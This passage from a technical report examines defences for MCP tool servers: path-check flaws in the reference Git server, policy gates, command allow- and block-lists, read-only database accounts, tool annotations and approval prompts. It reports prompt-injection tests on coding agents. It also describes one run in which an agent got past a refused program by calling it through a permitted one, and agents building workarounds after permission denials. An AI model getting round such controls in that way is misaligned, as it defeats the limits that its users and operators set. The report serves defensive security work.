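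Only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases involved bypassing an explicit check in the source code, and in most of the others there was no check to bypass. The numbers above, by contrast, make flawed checks look like the larger problem and suggest that developers try to restrict paths more often than they forget to. The two counts differ partly because the URL rule also catches code that cannot disclose local files, and partly because one repository can produce many similar findings. A quarter of the flagged repositories accounted for 52.5% of the findings. Neither count is a random sample, but the confirmed cases are better evidence about exposed files.

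The pattern also differs by language. Node files (JavaScript and TypeScript) produced 54.3% of all findings, and Python files 42.6%. Python files accounted for 53.8% of the missing checks, while Node files accounted for 57% to 63% of each kind of flawed check. Huang and colleagues attribute the Node pattern to the official TypeScript SDK, which has no built-in function for keeping a path inside a directory, so developers write their own and get it wrong.

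That explanation is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it. They are shares of findings, not rates per server, so they don't show that a Python server is more likely than a Node server to lack a check. Node's shares of the flawed-check findings are also only a few points above its share of all findings.

### Three missing boundaries in the Git server

The MCP project's reference Git server shows that a boundary can be missing at several points in one program. Git keeps the history of a folder known as a repository. To record a change, a user stages a file, which copies its contents into Git's database, and then commits it. The diff command displays what has been staged.

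CVE-2025-68143 concerned `git_init`, a tool that could create a repository anywhere the server's process could reach, according to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025). The server's other tools worked only on existing repositories, which gave other folders some protection. `git_init` removed that protection because it could turn a private folder into a repository. The other tools could then stage and display the folder's files without leaving the repository they had been given.

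Checking that files stay inside their repository would not have helped, because `git_init` had already created the repository in the wrong place. The developers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25, saying the server was meant only for existing repositories. Users lose a feature, but there is no check left that could later turn out to be faulty.

In CVE-2026-27735, the repository was legitimate, but the `git_add` tool did not verify that the files it was asked to stage were inside it, according to MITRE's *mcp-server-git : Path traversal in git_add allows staging files outside repository boundaries* (2026). The tool passed the list of files to a function in GitPython, a library for working with Git from Python. That function did not enforce the boundary for relative paths and stored the contents of outside files in Git's database. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) notes that a later commit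 and push could then send those contents to another machine.

Git's command-line program refuses to stage a file from outside the repository. Version 2026.1.14 of the server fixes the defect by calling that program instead of the library function. Git, which defines what a repository is, now does the check, so the server's developers don't have to maintain a second version of the rule. The defect shows that two interfaces to the same operation may enforce different limits. Someone reviewing only the Git server's code would have seen a harmless-looking call to a well-known library.

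The call to `git_add` contained the path of the outside file, so an attentive user could have noticed it in the approval prompt. A later call to display the staged changes returned the file's contents, but that call named only the proper repository. When Huang and colleagues ran their three tests on the old version, the sequence returned the planted credentials without the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, staging an ordinary file worked, but staging the credentials produced a permission error. They did not run these tests on `git_init`, and based their finding about it on reading the code.

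A third defect affected the startup option that restricts the server to one repository. According to GitLab, versions before 2025.12.18 did not check the repository named in each call against that setting, so an agent could work on any other repository the process could reach. The fix resolves symbolic links in both paths and confirms that the requested repository is inside the configured one before any Git operation runs.

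The server therefore needed to limit where a repository may be created, which repository a call may use, and which files may be added to it. Its developers added these limits in three releases over less than four months, and adding one did not remove the need for the others.

### How far the figures reach

The permitted set is the least certain part of the study. A language model drafted each policy from the launch configuration, the path arguments and the tool's description. The researchers' software then widened the policy to cover paths that the tool's code used, and checked that a normal call still worked. Nobody compared the results with boundaries drawn by experts. The test reports legitimate access as a violation if a policy is too narrow, and misses real violations if it is too wide. The widening step could cause such misses, since the policy may end up permitting an unjustified file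 because the tool's code refers to it.

Huang and colleagues measured two of their static classifiers against about 300 hand-labelled examples each. The classifier for tools with a gap between contract and effect was right in 99.5% of the cases where it reported a problem, and the classifier for checks that can be bypassed was right in 95.3%. These results show that the classifiers sort code well, but not that the inferred boundaries were correct. The 13 findings that the team chose to report to developers have firmer support, because the source code or configuration contained evidence of the intended limit for 11 of them.

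The study also provides much more evidence about reading files than about damaging them. Its definition includes writes, but the main test checks whether the tool's response contains a file's contents. A tool that deletes or overwrites a file may return only a success message, so a tester has to compare the disk before and after the call to detect the damage. Huang and colleagues did this for one server, mcp-architect, which joined a project identifier from the call to its storage directory without checking the resulting path. The server wrote a marker file outside that directory, and the sandbox blocked the same write. They did not systematically measure unauthorised creation, modification or deletion, so the 150 cases can't show how many servers would let an agent destroy files outside their stated purpose.

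The sample consists mostly of servers that are easy to start. Only 34.2% of the listings reached an attempted start. Of those, 86.3% of the Python servers and 72.7% of the Node servers started, compared with 23.5% of the Go servers and 11.9% of the Rust servers. Node and Python servers made up 97% of the resulting collection, and one registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started.

A convenient sample of this kind can make servers look more carefully built than they are. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135 and did not repair those that failed to start. In this sample, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional labels that indicate to a client whether, for example, a tool is read-only, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set. Afsar compared labels, not file access, so the results cannot be used to correct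 the numbers from Huang and colleagues.

The figure of 150 counts pairs of tools and policies, several of which may belong to one server, and the filters had selected candidates likely to disclose a file, so dividing it by 2,818 or 21,097 would not give a meaningful prevalence rate. The number of affected tools could be much higher, because the tests miss effects that never appear in a response and conditions that the test set-up did not reproduce. They also cover only selected sequences of calls. For example, one tool might write a file that another later reads. Even if each tool stayed inside its own boundary, together they could disclose something that neither should.

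The tests assume that the agent makes the tool call. They do not measure how often planted text would cause a current model to make such a call, or how often a user would refuse it.

### A shared path check and a declared scope

Huang and colleagues propose one remedy for the protocol and another for developers, a path-checking helper in the SDK so that each developer does not have to write the comparison. The Python SDK already has such a helper, the `safe_join` function described earlier. According to Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety*, the SDK also automatically rejects absolute paths, null bytes and paths that climb above their starting point before the developer's own function runs.

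The SDK's automatic checks apply only to resource addresses, whereas the flaws in the Git server involved tool arguments. Even for resources, the SDK cannot determine which directory the developer means to serve, so the documentation calls the checks a "heuristic pre-filter".

For TypeScript, Model Context Protocol's *Resources* gives an example of a path check that developers write into their own servers. The example resolves symbolic links in the requested path but not in the path of the served directory. The same mismatch makes a server refuse every file under `/tmp` on macOS. If the SDK provided the check as a shared function, its maintainers could fix the fault once, instead of leaving each developer who copied the example to fix it separately.

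A helper such as `safe_join` works only if the developer calls it and knows what boundary to give it. The developer of `git_add` would first have had to realise that the library opened files outside the boundary. In `git_init`, the helper would have needed a workspace directory to compare the path with, and the tool had none.

A tool's input schema can specify that `files` is a list of strings, but the Model Context Protocol's tool definition has no standard field for where those files may be. Huang and colleagues suggest adding one, `fs_scope`, that lists the paths a tool may read and which of those it may also write to. The client could show this scope to the user before approval and then enforce it on the server.

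Enforcing a server's declared scope matters more than the declaration itself. If the client enforces that scope, a server that understates its needs only makes its own tools fail, and the remaining danger is that the user accepts a scope that is too broad. Without enforcement, a faulty or malicious server can declare one folder and read another. In a blog post on proposed new tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes hints, which inform a client's decisions, from contracts, which must be true, and places contracts in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. By this distinction, `fs_scope` could appear in a tool's definition, but something outside the server would have to enforce it.

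Enforcing a different scope for each tool is harder than enforcing one scope for the whole server. An operating-system sandbox normally restricts a whole process, and a server usually runs all its tools in one process. If one tool needs to write to a repository and another only needs to read it, the process needs permission to write, so a flaw in the reading tool can let it write too. A client could avoid this by running tools with different scopes in separate processes, but this would make the server more complicated.

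The Model Context Protocol's working group on file systems has left sandboxing by the host out of its scope. Its *Filesystems Charter*, dated August 2026, covers a standard way for agents to write results back to a server's resources. It also excludes any policy on who may write, apart from pointing to the existing authorisation rules. An earlier proposal for file access brokered by the client closed in January 2026. An organisation that runs both the client and the server could put a file scope in `_meta`, a part of the tool definition reserved for custom fields, and have its own client enforce it, but other clients would ignore the field.

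## Which operations a server offers and which it refuses

Even an enforced file scope limits only where a tool may act, so the developer also has to decide which operations the server will carry out. The most reliable way to refuse an operation is not to implement it, because then no tool argument can trigger it.

### Leaving out the delete tool

The reference Filesystem server offers 13 tools, none of which deletes files or directories. Its README lists deleting directories as a feature, but the tool list that kundro reproduces has no tool for it. If a model calls `delete_file` anyway, the server can only return an error, whatever the path and whatever text prompted the call. The developers of the reference Git server removed `git_init` on the same principle. The Filesystem server's move tool also fails if the destination already exists, so a move can't overwrite an existing file.

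An agent can still destroy data when a server has no delete tool. `write_file` replaces the whole content of an existing file, so calling it with an empty string empties the file. `edit_file` can delete a passage. `move_file` keeps the content but takes the file away from where other programs expect it. A developer who wants to prevent loss therefore has to consider what each tool can do to existing data.

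The omission also applies to only one server. If the host is connected to a second server with a tool that runs commands, the agent can delete the file through that server.

### Read-only modes

A read-only mode removes every tool that changes anything. In the Filesystem server, this would leave nine of the 13 tools. The user chooses the mode when starting the server, so it is fixed before the model makes its first call. A call to a missing tool returns an error. The file server rust-mcp-filesystem works this way unless the user enables writing. The Filesystem server's README describes no such mode, but a user can mount a folder as read-only. The write tools then stay on the list, and the operating system refuses the write.

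A read-only mode works only if the developer has classified every tool correctly. A tool that appears only to read may also change something, as when fetching messages marks them as read. The mode also doesn't prevent an agent from disclosing what it reads. Its main drawback is that the agent can't do any work that requires a change, which may explain why products rarely start in it. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 coding agents and confirmed a read-only mode in 31 of them, but in 30 of those the user has to turn it on.

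### Narrow tools with typed arguments

A narrow tool does one job and accepts only the values that job needs. For example, `archive_log` might take a log identifier and a month. The server looks up the identifier in its own list, checks that the month is in range, and builds the file operation itself. No argument lets the model specify another directory or operation. If a value has the wrong type or is out of range, the server returns an error that names the argument.

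A call can be well formed and still be wrong at that moment, for example because the log is still in use. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a check for such cases, called a gate, as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gate runs before the tool, writes nothing and does not use a language model. If it rejects the call, the agent receives a structured message instead of the tool's result and can change its plan.

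Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a more elaborate gate with three kinds of rule. A permit places a call in an authorised class. A requirement adds a condition, such as the customer having confirmed this exact exchange. A forbid rules the call out. The gate allows a call only if:

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error)

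The gate refuses any operation that nobody has considered, because it has no permit. A broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement. Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. The proof does not show that the rules are right, or that the gate receives accurate facts about the order or the customer.

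The last condition in the formula determines what happens when the check fails. LEANGUARD refuses the call, for example when it cannot read an order's status. *Reason Less, Verify More* makes the opposite choice. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and lets the call through, so that a bug in the gate does not block legitimate work. For a destructive operation, refusing is the better default, because a false refusal wastes some time and a false approval may destroy data. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, found a defect that made a gate for Linux commands allow commands it could not parse. The gate produced an action with no target and found no violation. The repaired gate refuses such commands.

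A gate can also track earlier calls. LEANGUARD records an approved call before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown. This prevents a second refund when an agent sends one, receives no reply and tries again. The NSA notes that MCP itself does not ensure that a repeated call has no further effect.

Typed arguments don't help when the model sends a valid identifier for the wrong object, as when it confuses two logs. They also offer little protection if the developer adds a general tool whose only argument is a command, because the schema can then require only that the argument be text. In attack tests of LEANGUARD, 13% of the calls it stopped went to tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands.

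### Permitted commands without a shell

Some servers exist to run commands, for example to build or test a project. The safer design is to keep a list of permitted programs. Each call supplies a program name and a separate list of arguments. The server checks the name against its list, checks the arguments, and starts the program directly. If the program is not on the list, the server refuses the call.

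A server that starts a program directly bypasses the shell, which normally interprets the command line. A shell gives some characters a special meaning, so one line can start several programs or feed one program's output into another. Without the shell, those characters are ordinary text, so an argument can't become a second command.

A list of permitted programs is a weak control because a program's name reveals little about what it will do. Interpreters, build tools and test runners run other code, and an agent that can edit the project can often edit that code too. Permitting one of these programs can therefore come close to permitting everything the server's account can do. A stricter list also specifies the exact arguments, so the agent can run the project's test suite but cannot use the test program in any other way. Each entry then works like a narrow tool, though the tests can still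 do whatever the account allows.

### Forbidden commands and patterns

A server with a forbidden list runs commands by default and refuses only those whose text matches names or patterns its developer considers dangerous. Developers find this convenient because it doesn't interrupt existing work.

A list of forbidden commands cannot be complete, because the filter examines only the text of a command, and the same harmful effect can be expressed in an unlimited number of ways. Different programs can produce it, and a harmless-looking program can start another one or assemble an instruction while it runs. Computability theory also implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether running it will delete a file. A filter must therefore let some harmful commands through or refuse some harmless ones. In practice it often does both, since a command that searches the documentation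 for a forbidden word may be blocked too.

Text rules can also change meaning when moved to another system. Jing translated a set of rules from Windows to Linux and found that one no longer protected the intended location, because environment variable names are case-sensitive on Linux but not on Windows.

A list of forbidden operations, like a path check with gaps, protects better against mistakes than against attacks, so it should only supplement a stricter control.

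Jing's own gate checks what a command does, not how it is written. It identifies the action, the files involved (after following links) and the program, then applies its rules to that description. If it cannot list a command's effects, it marks the command as undecidable. The description covers only files, so the gate misses effects on the network. It also checks successive commands separately, even when one depends on another.

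### Attacks blocked and useful work lost

Zhu and colleagues tested several of these restrictions in coding agents, all running GLM-5.2. They planted misleading instructions in ordinary programming tasks and ran each task ten times per agent with a restriction on and ten times with it off. Separate programs checked whether the requested work was complete and whether the planted instructions had taken effect. The table gives the share of each kind of check that succeeded.

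| Restriction | Agents | Tasks | Attack checks, off → on | Work checks, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved MCP tools | 6 | 3 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 2 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Permitted commands | 6 | 2 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Forbidden commands | 4 | 2 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because each used different tasks and attacks. The restrictions were also settings in the agents' own software, not checks in an MCP server.

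Limiting the agents to approved tools removed about a third of the attack effects without reducing the work they finished. Many of the remaining effects persisted because some approved tools could still change protected data, just as a server with no delete tool can still overwrite files through `write_file`.

Read-only mode halved the useful work, almost entirely because the tasks required lasting changes. It prevented few attacks in absolute terms, because only 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without it.

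The average for permitted commands combines very different results from the two tasks. In one, the list reduced attack success to zero for three of the agents. In the other, between 37% and 100% of the attack checks still succeeded, depending on the agent. In one such run that Zhu and colleagues traced, the list refused an unauthorised checking program, and the agent then ran it through another program that the list permitted. This workaround was unnecessary, since the agent completed the same task in a separate run without the checking program.

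Lists of forbidden commands have the best figures in the table, although they are the weakest design in principle. The planted instructions asked for particular actions, such as deleting a database table or copying a signing key, and they were the same whether the list was on or off. The test therefore shows that a list can stop harmful commands it covers, but not how well it would withstand someone who searches for a gap. Another agent, gptme, has a built-in list that users cannot turn off, and 40.0% of the attack checks succeeded against it, about the same rate as for the other agents with no list active. Agents also completed more tasks successfully with the list on, partly because the attacks had spoiled their work without it. Of the 29 additional successes, 15 were reports that no longer contained key material.

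Sankar and colleagues gave simulated customer-service tasks to five small models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. With it, they carried out none. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with the gate and explained refusals, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gate stopped 1,702 calls across its test runs. Of these, 164 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's policy, so roughly one refusal in ten may have been false by the benchmark's standard.

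The gate reduced success on legitimate tasks much more in a second benchmark, where it let agents read a customer's own records and public data but gave them no write permission. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success of attacks that instructed the agent directly fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. In the telecom part of the benchmark, the legitimate tasks required no writing, and the agents did as well as they had without the gate.

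Jing tested 65 prepared sets of commands, 57 of them harmful and eight harmless. Without the gate, 25 of the harmful sets took effect. When the system enforced the gate's denials, none did, and all eight harmless sets ran. The gate can also return "ask", which means a person should review the command. When the system blocked those cases too, it stopped all eight harmless sets and prevented no further harm. The "ask" results came from comment lines and other text that the test software had wrapped around the real commands. Once Jing removed that text, blocking "ask" cases caused no false refusals.

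In a separate audit of 216 older test cases, the gate allowed 30 that it should have refused under the original expectations. Jing attributes 20 of them to errors in adapting the cases to Linux. The other 10 involve real differences between the platforms, and only these could indicate something the gate fails to detect.

A gate must also receive the calls it is meant to check. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) compared the same policy in an application's own code, in an agent's hook, in a network proxy and in an MCP gateway, which relays calls between the client and its servers. The decisions agreed in all 1,865 comparisons. But 1,195 of the 1,540 test cases could not be sent through the MCP gateway, mostly because of how the test's adapters were configured. The agreement therefore covers only part of the policy at the gateway, the interception point that matters most for MCP.

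Speed is a smaller obstacle. The median decision took 91.8 milliseconds at the MCP gateway and 39.5 milliseconds in the application's own code. The rules themselves can run far faster. *NOMOS* (2026) reports an average of 3 microseconds per decision for compiled rules, while the alternative it tested needed one language model call for every state-changing decision.

None of these studies provides a sound false-refusal rate for command filters in MCP servers. Zhu and colleagues measured finished work, not refused calls. LEANGUARD enforces business rules on typed calls, and its tests used small models. Jing wrote both the gate's rules and most of its test cases, and the harmless set had only eight cases. The results support the more modest conclusion that how much a restriction hinders a task depends mainly on whether the task needs the operation it removes.

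### Query filters and database rights

A database server often has one broad tool that accepts a query in SQL, a language that can read, change and delete data. The developer can restrict the tool by inspecting each query or by limiting the permissions of the database account that the server uses.

A query filter checks the query text for statements that write and returns an error if it finds one. It has the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands. Allowing only statements that begin as reads is stricter, but these can still call functions stored in the database, whose effects do not appear in the query text. A filter that parses the query will make fewer errors than one that searches for words, but it still has to interpret every query exactly as the database does, and any difference could let a write through.

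The alternative is a database account that cannot write. In PostgreSQL, for example, an administrator could create an account called `agent_reader` and give it access to two tables:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO agent_reader;
```

If the server's database account has permission only to read certain tables, the database refuses to let it change those tables or read any others. The database checks permissions after identifying which tables the query uses, so the wording of the query makes no difference. It returns a permission error, which the server can pass on to the agent.

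A server's read-only database account may inherit additional access from a group, and some stored functions run with the rights of their creator, so the administrator has to check both. The account can also submit a query heavy enough to slow the database down, so queries need a time limit.

Limits on read access matter too. In the Coalition for Secure AI's support-ticket example, injected text could expose private tables. A filter that rejected only writes would have allowed the queries that read those tables, and so would a read-only account with access to the whole database. The database would have refused those queries if the account had been able to read only the tickets.

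*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) combines rules with account rights. The data owner sets a policy for which calls are eligible, a second policy can narrow it for a particular agent, and the database credential sets the outer limit, so a mistake in either policy can expose no more than the credential allows.

Within that limit, a query check can still return a clearer explanation than a database error and enforce conditions that ordinary table rights do not express, such as a maximum number of rows. How much this adds is hard to say, because there appears to be no published test that sends the same harmful and harmless queries through both a query check and a restricted account.

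### Overwrites, size limits and previews

Servers that must offer a destructive operation can still make accidental damage less likely. The simplest measure is to refuse to overwrite an existing file. The Filesystem server's `write_file` already detects when the name is taken, so it would only have to return an error instead of replacing the old file.

A separate tool could handle deliberate overwrites of existing files and require a fingerprint of the version the agent last read. If the file had changed since then, the fingerprint would not match and the server would refuse the write. This would protect a user's recent edits from an agent working with an old copy, but not from an agent that has read the current version and misjudged it.

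Size limits restrict how much damage one call can do. The NSA recommends that servers check arguments for expected ranges and excessive sizes. For a destructive tool, the server might limit how many files a call moves, how much text it removes or how many database rows it changes. An agent can split a large deletion into many small calls, so the server also needs a running total. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, so the gate refuses a call to spend another 70 but would accept one for 40. Setting these limits takes judgement, because a legitimate clean-up can look much like a destructive mistake.

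A preview, or dry run, shows what a call would do without carrying it out. The Filesystem server's `edit_file` has a `dryRun` option that returns the proposed changes line by line, and the README recommends using it before every edit. However, the option is off by default, and the model decides whether to turn it on, which it has little reason to do when it is confident in a bad edit.

A server could require a preview by splitting the operation into two tools. The first would return the proposed change with a single-use code, and the second would carry out only the change tied to that code, so the agent couldn't preview one change and make another. Jing's system has a similar mechanism for approvals. Its codes are tied to the action, the files, the full arguments and a fingerprint of the content, so a repeated or altered request fails. But if only the agent reads the preview, it may repeat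 its original misjudgement, so an important change also needs human confirmation.

An MCP server for a database can limit how many rows an operation changes by using a transaction, which groups changes so that the database can undo them together. The server makes the change inside the transaction, reads the number of affected rows, and rolls the transaction back if the number exceeds the limit. The count is exact for the data at that moment. Rolling back doesn't reverse anything outside the database, such as an email that the change triggered, and the transaction can block other users while it runs.

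None of these measures recovers data once a change has gone through, which is why backups and delayed deletion are still necessary.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

Clients normally pass errors back to the model, so an agent may respond to a refused deletion by trying another method. The server writes the error message but cannot control what the agent does next.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under restrictions that appeared only as ordinary system errors, so the agents were refused without an explanation. On tasks with a known solution under the restrictions, the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%, but the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. In two tasks they studied closely, almost all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds, such as compiling tools they could not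 install.

Persistence was often the right response in those tests, because a permitted solution existed. But when a server refuses to delete a customer's data, a workaround would defeat the purpose of the refusal. An agent can't tell which situation it is in from an error such as "permission denied".

Explaining refusals reduces repeated attempts, but only to a limited extent. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 cases and found that agents ran into repeated denials in 56% of them when the message gave a structured reason, 70% when it was generic and 77% when there was no message. With LEANGUARD, adding the broken rule and a hint to a bare denial reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised task success for four of the five models, but lowered it for the largest.

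The effect of a refusal depends on the agent. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused when its documents could not answer a question. On average, two agents gave up on 83.7% of such questions when the tool explained its refusal, 79.5% when it refused without explanation, and 29.2% when it gave a milder warning. A third agent, Search-R1, almost never gave up and instead searched more often. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), one model sent the same malformed call four times even though the error named the missing fields. Those calls were faulty rather than forbidden, but the result shows that a clear message can fail to change a model's behavior even when it contains all the information needed to correct the call.

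The message should therefore make plain that the refusal is deliberate and what the agent should do next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses messages with a reason and a suggestion, so that the agent can stop or change course. For a file server, such a message might read:

> This server refused the request because its policy does not allow overwriting existing files. No files have changed. Do not try another path, tool or server to get the same result. Stop and ask the user how to proceed.

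When a server refuses a call and says that it changed nothing, that statement has to be true. If a call covers 20 files and the server finds a forbidden one after changing 11, the agent will wrongly believe that the folder is unchanged. The server can avoid this by checking all 20 files before changing any. If something still fails partway through, the message should list the files that have changed.

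A refusal message should not reveal more than the agent needs. If the server returns different errors for forbidden and missing files, the agent can learn which files exist outside its directory. A suggested alternative, such as a smaller refund, may be useful, but only if the user would still want it.

The published comparisons measured repeated calls, task success and unanswered questions. They did not test whether an instruction to stop and ask keeps an agent from making a forbidden deletion another way. An agent following injected text may ignore the instruction.

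## Warning labels and human approval before a destructive call

The client or the server can ask the user to approve a destructive call instead of refusing it. Asking about every call would produce too many prompts, so the software has to identify which calls need approval.

### What the labels tell a client

To help with this, a server can attach labels called tool annotations to its tools. They have been part of the protocol since March 2025. Four of them describe what a tool does, and Model Context Protocol gives the following defaults and uses for them.

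| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy data, not only add to it | true | Warn the user and ask |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | true | Check its output for untrusted content |

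The defaults assume the worst case, so a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that can destroy data. A client can also base a policy on the labels, such as allowing read-only tools, asking the user before running destructive ones, and blocking open-world tools once the session has read private data. The last rule exists because an agent that has read both private data and an attacker's text may send the data out.

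The reference Filesystem server marks nine of its 13 tools as read-only. kundro reproduces its labels for the other four:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `idempotentHint` | `destructiveHint` | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_directory` | false | true | false | Creating the same directory again does nothing |
| `write_file` | false | true | true | Overwrites existing files |
| `edit_file` | false | false | true | Repeated edits can fail or apply twice |
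| `move_file` | false | false | true | Deletes the source file |

These labels depend on the developer's judgement. An earlier version of the code, which Glama reproduces, labelled `move_file` as non-destructive. Either label is defensible, since a move keeps the content but removes the file from its old location.

The server also sets `openWorldHint` to false for every tool because it works only on the local disk. But a downloaded document on that disk can still contain injected text, and a client that checks only the output of open-world tools would miss it.

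Each label applies to every call of a tool. `write_file` counts as destructive even when it creates a new file, so a client that asks for approval before every call to a destructive tool will also ask about harmless ones. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project is considering whether servers should be able to set annotations at runtime.

### Labels from an untrusted server

A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information that it could not trust. MCP's developers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much to rely on it.

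A client can safely use an untrusted server's labels to make its checks stricter, such as by adding a prompt before any tool labelled destructive. If the label is false, the user only has to click through an unnecessary prompt. But if the client skips a prompt because a tool is labelled read-only, and that label is false, the user could lose files.

In March 2026, most clients trusted all installed servers equally, so they could believe a malicious server's labels. Most tools in Afsar's random sample had no labels, and a client that applied the defaults strictly would ask the user to approve calls to all the unlabelled tools, including those that only read.

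### What an approval prompt shows

Suppose an agent tidying `/work/app` tries to merge two sets of notes by calling `write_file` with the path `/work/app/notes.txt` and the merged text. The tool is marked as destructive, so the client holds the call and shows the user an approval prompt. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show the tool's inputs, so the user should see the tool's name, the path and the new text. If the user approves, the client sends the call and the server replaces the file.

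The call doesn't contain the old text of `notes.txt`, so unless the client reads the file and displays the difference, the user has to remember that text to know what will be lost. As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so the user might not have known that the tool was labelled destructive.

The approval prompt also can't show what the server can actually access, and a faulty path check may cause the server to act on a different file from the one displayed.

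Approval also doesn't cover later changes to the tool, which a client can accept without asking the user again. Under the July 2026 protocol, a server should announce changes, but only to clients that have subscribed to these notices. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, each tool list also comes with a limit on how long a client may keep using its stored copy. The July version forbids a server from changing its set of tools as a side effect of other requests, but a malicious server can ignore this rule.

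A client can detect changed tool definitions by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when the user reviews the tools. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a program that does this from between the client and the server. Its developers acknowledged that the hash left out annotations, so a server could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without triggering a new review, and a client that relied on the label would stop asking for approval. A hash of the definition also cannot detect an update that changes the server's code but not the definition. To catch those changes, the user has to pin the server to a specific version and review each update.

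### What "always allow" removes

Many clients let users approve a tool permanently. If the approval covers the whole tool, the user no longer sees the path or content of each call. Someone might approve `write_file` while the agent is creating new notes, and the same approval would later let the agent empty a configuration file. The approval also still applies after the tool changes, unless the client has tied it to a fingerprint of the tool.

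Such rules are common in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had either turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The figures cover shell commands, not MCP tools, but they show how often users give up approval where a mistake could do the most damage.

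### How a server can ask for confirmation

A server can also put its own question to the user, through a feature called elicitation. This has an advantage over the client's prompt, because the server can look at the disk first and tell the user what the call would destroy. Since July 2026, the server returns its question as the result of the call and waits for the client to try again, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes. For an overwrite, this would work as follows:

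1. The client sends the `write_file` call.
2. The server finds that the file exists. It changes nothing and returns a question, along with a token called `requestState`.
3. The client shows the question, and the user accepts, declines or dismisses it.
4. The client sends the same call again with the user's answer and the unchanged token.
5. The server checks both, then replaces the file or refuses.

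The result in step 2 might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Replace notes.txt? Its 48 lines will be lost.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "replace": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
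          },
          "required": ["replace"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "..."
}
```

The server should go ahead only if the action is "accept" and `replace` is true. Until then, it should leave the file untouched, because it must not assume that the client will ever retry.

The token passes through the client, which could alter it or attach it to a different call. If the token affects what the server permits, the server has to protect it against tampering. The high-level server in the official Python kit does this by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, that server encrypts the token, gives it a default lifetime of ten minutes, and ties it to the tool and its exact arguments, so a token issued for one file fails for another.

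The token can still work twice within that time, so a server that deletes things has to record which approvals it has used. Otherwise, a repeated request could delete a folder that the user has since recreated. The file may also change while the user is deciding, so the server should check that it still matches the version described in the approval request.

### Why the answer depends on the client

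None of these checks proves that a person answered, because the client's code fills in the answer. The Python kit's documentation includes an example client that accepts every request without asking anyone. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, also leaves it to the application to handle these questions, and its example returns made-up data. These are only teaching examples, but a server receives the same message from such a client as from one whose user read the question and clicked "accept".

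Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients to show which server sent a request and to offer clear ways to decline and cancel. It only recommends user approval controls and does not prescribe an interface. If a client has not declared support for elicitation, the server is not allowed to send it a request. The server should then refuse a destructive call, because otherwise a client could avoid the approval step by not supporting elicitation. A server that also accepts older connections needs to check the protocol version, since those connections cannot carry the new kind of result.

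The server's design can also weaken this safeguard. Glama lists a third-party file server that asks before overwriting a file unless the call contains `overwrite: true`. The model normally writes that argument, so an agent confident in a bad decision can skip the question.

A server can rely less on the client by sending the user to a web page to approve the call. In this form of elicitation, the client reports only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server checks directly whether the user completed the step there. The protocol offers this mode for sensitive operations such as payments, and it could also be used for deleting a production database. The page would need its own login, and the agent must not be able to operate the user's logged-in browser. For a local file server, this is probably too much work for both the developer and the user.

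### How carefully people read the prompts

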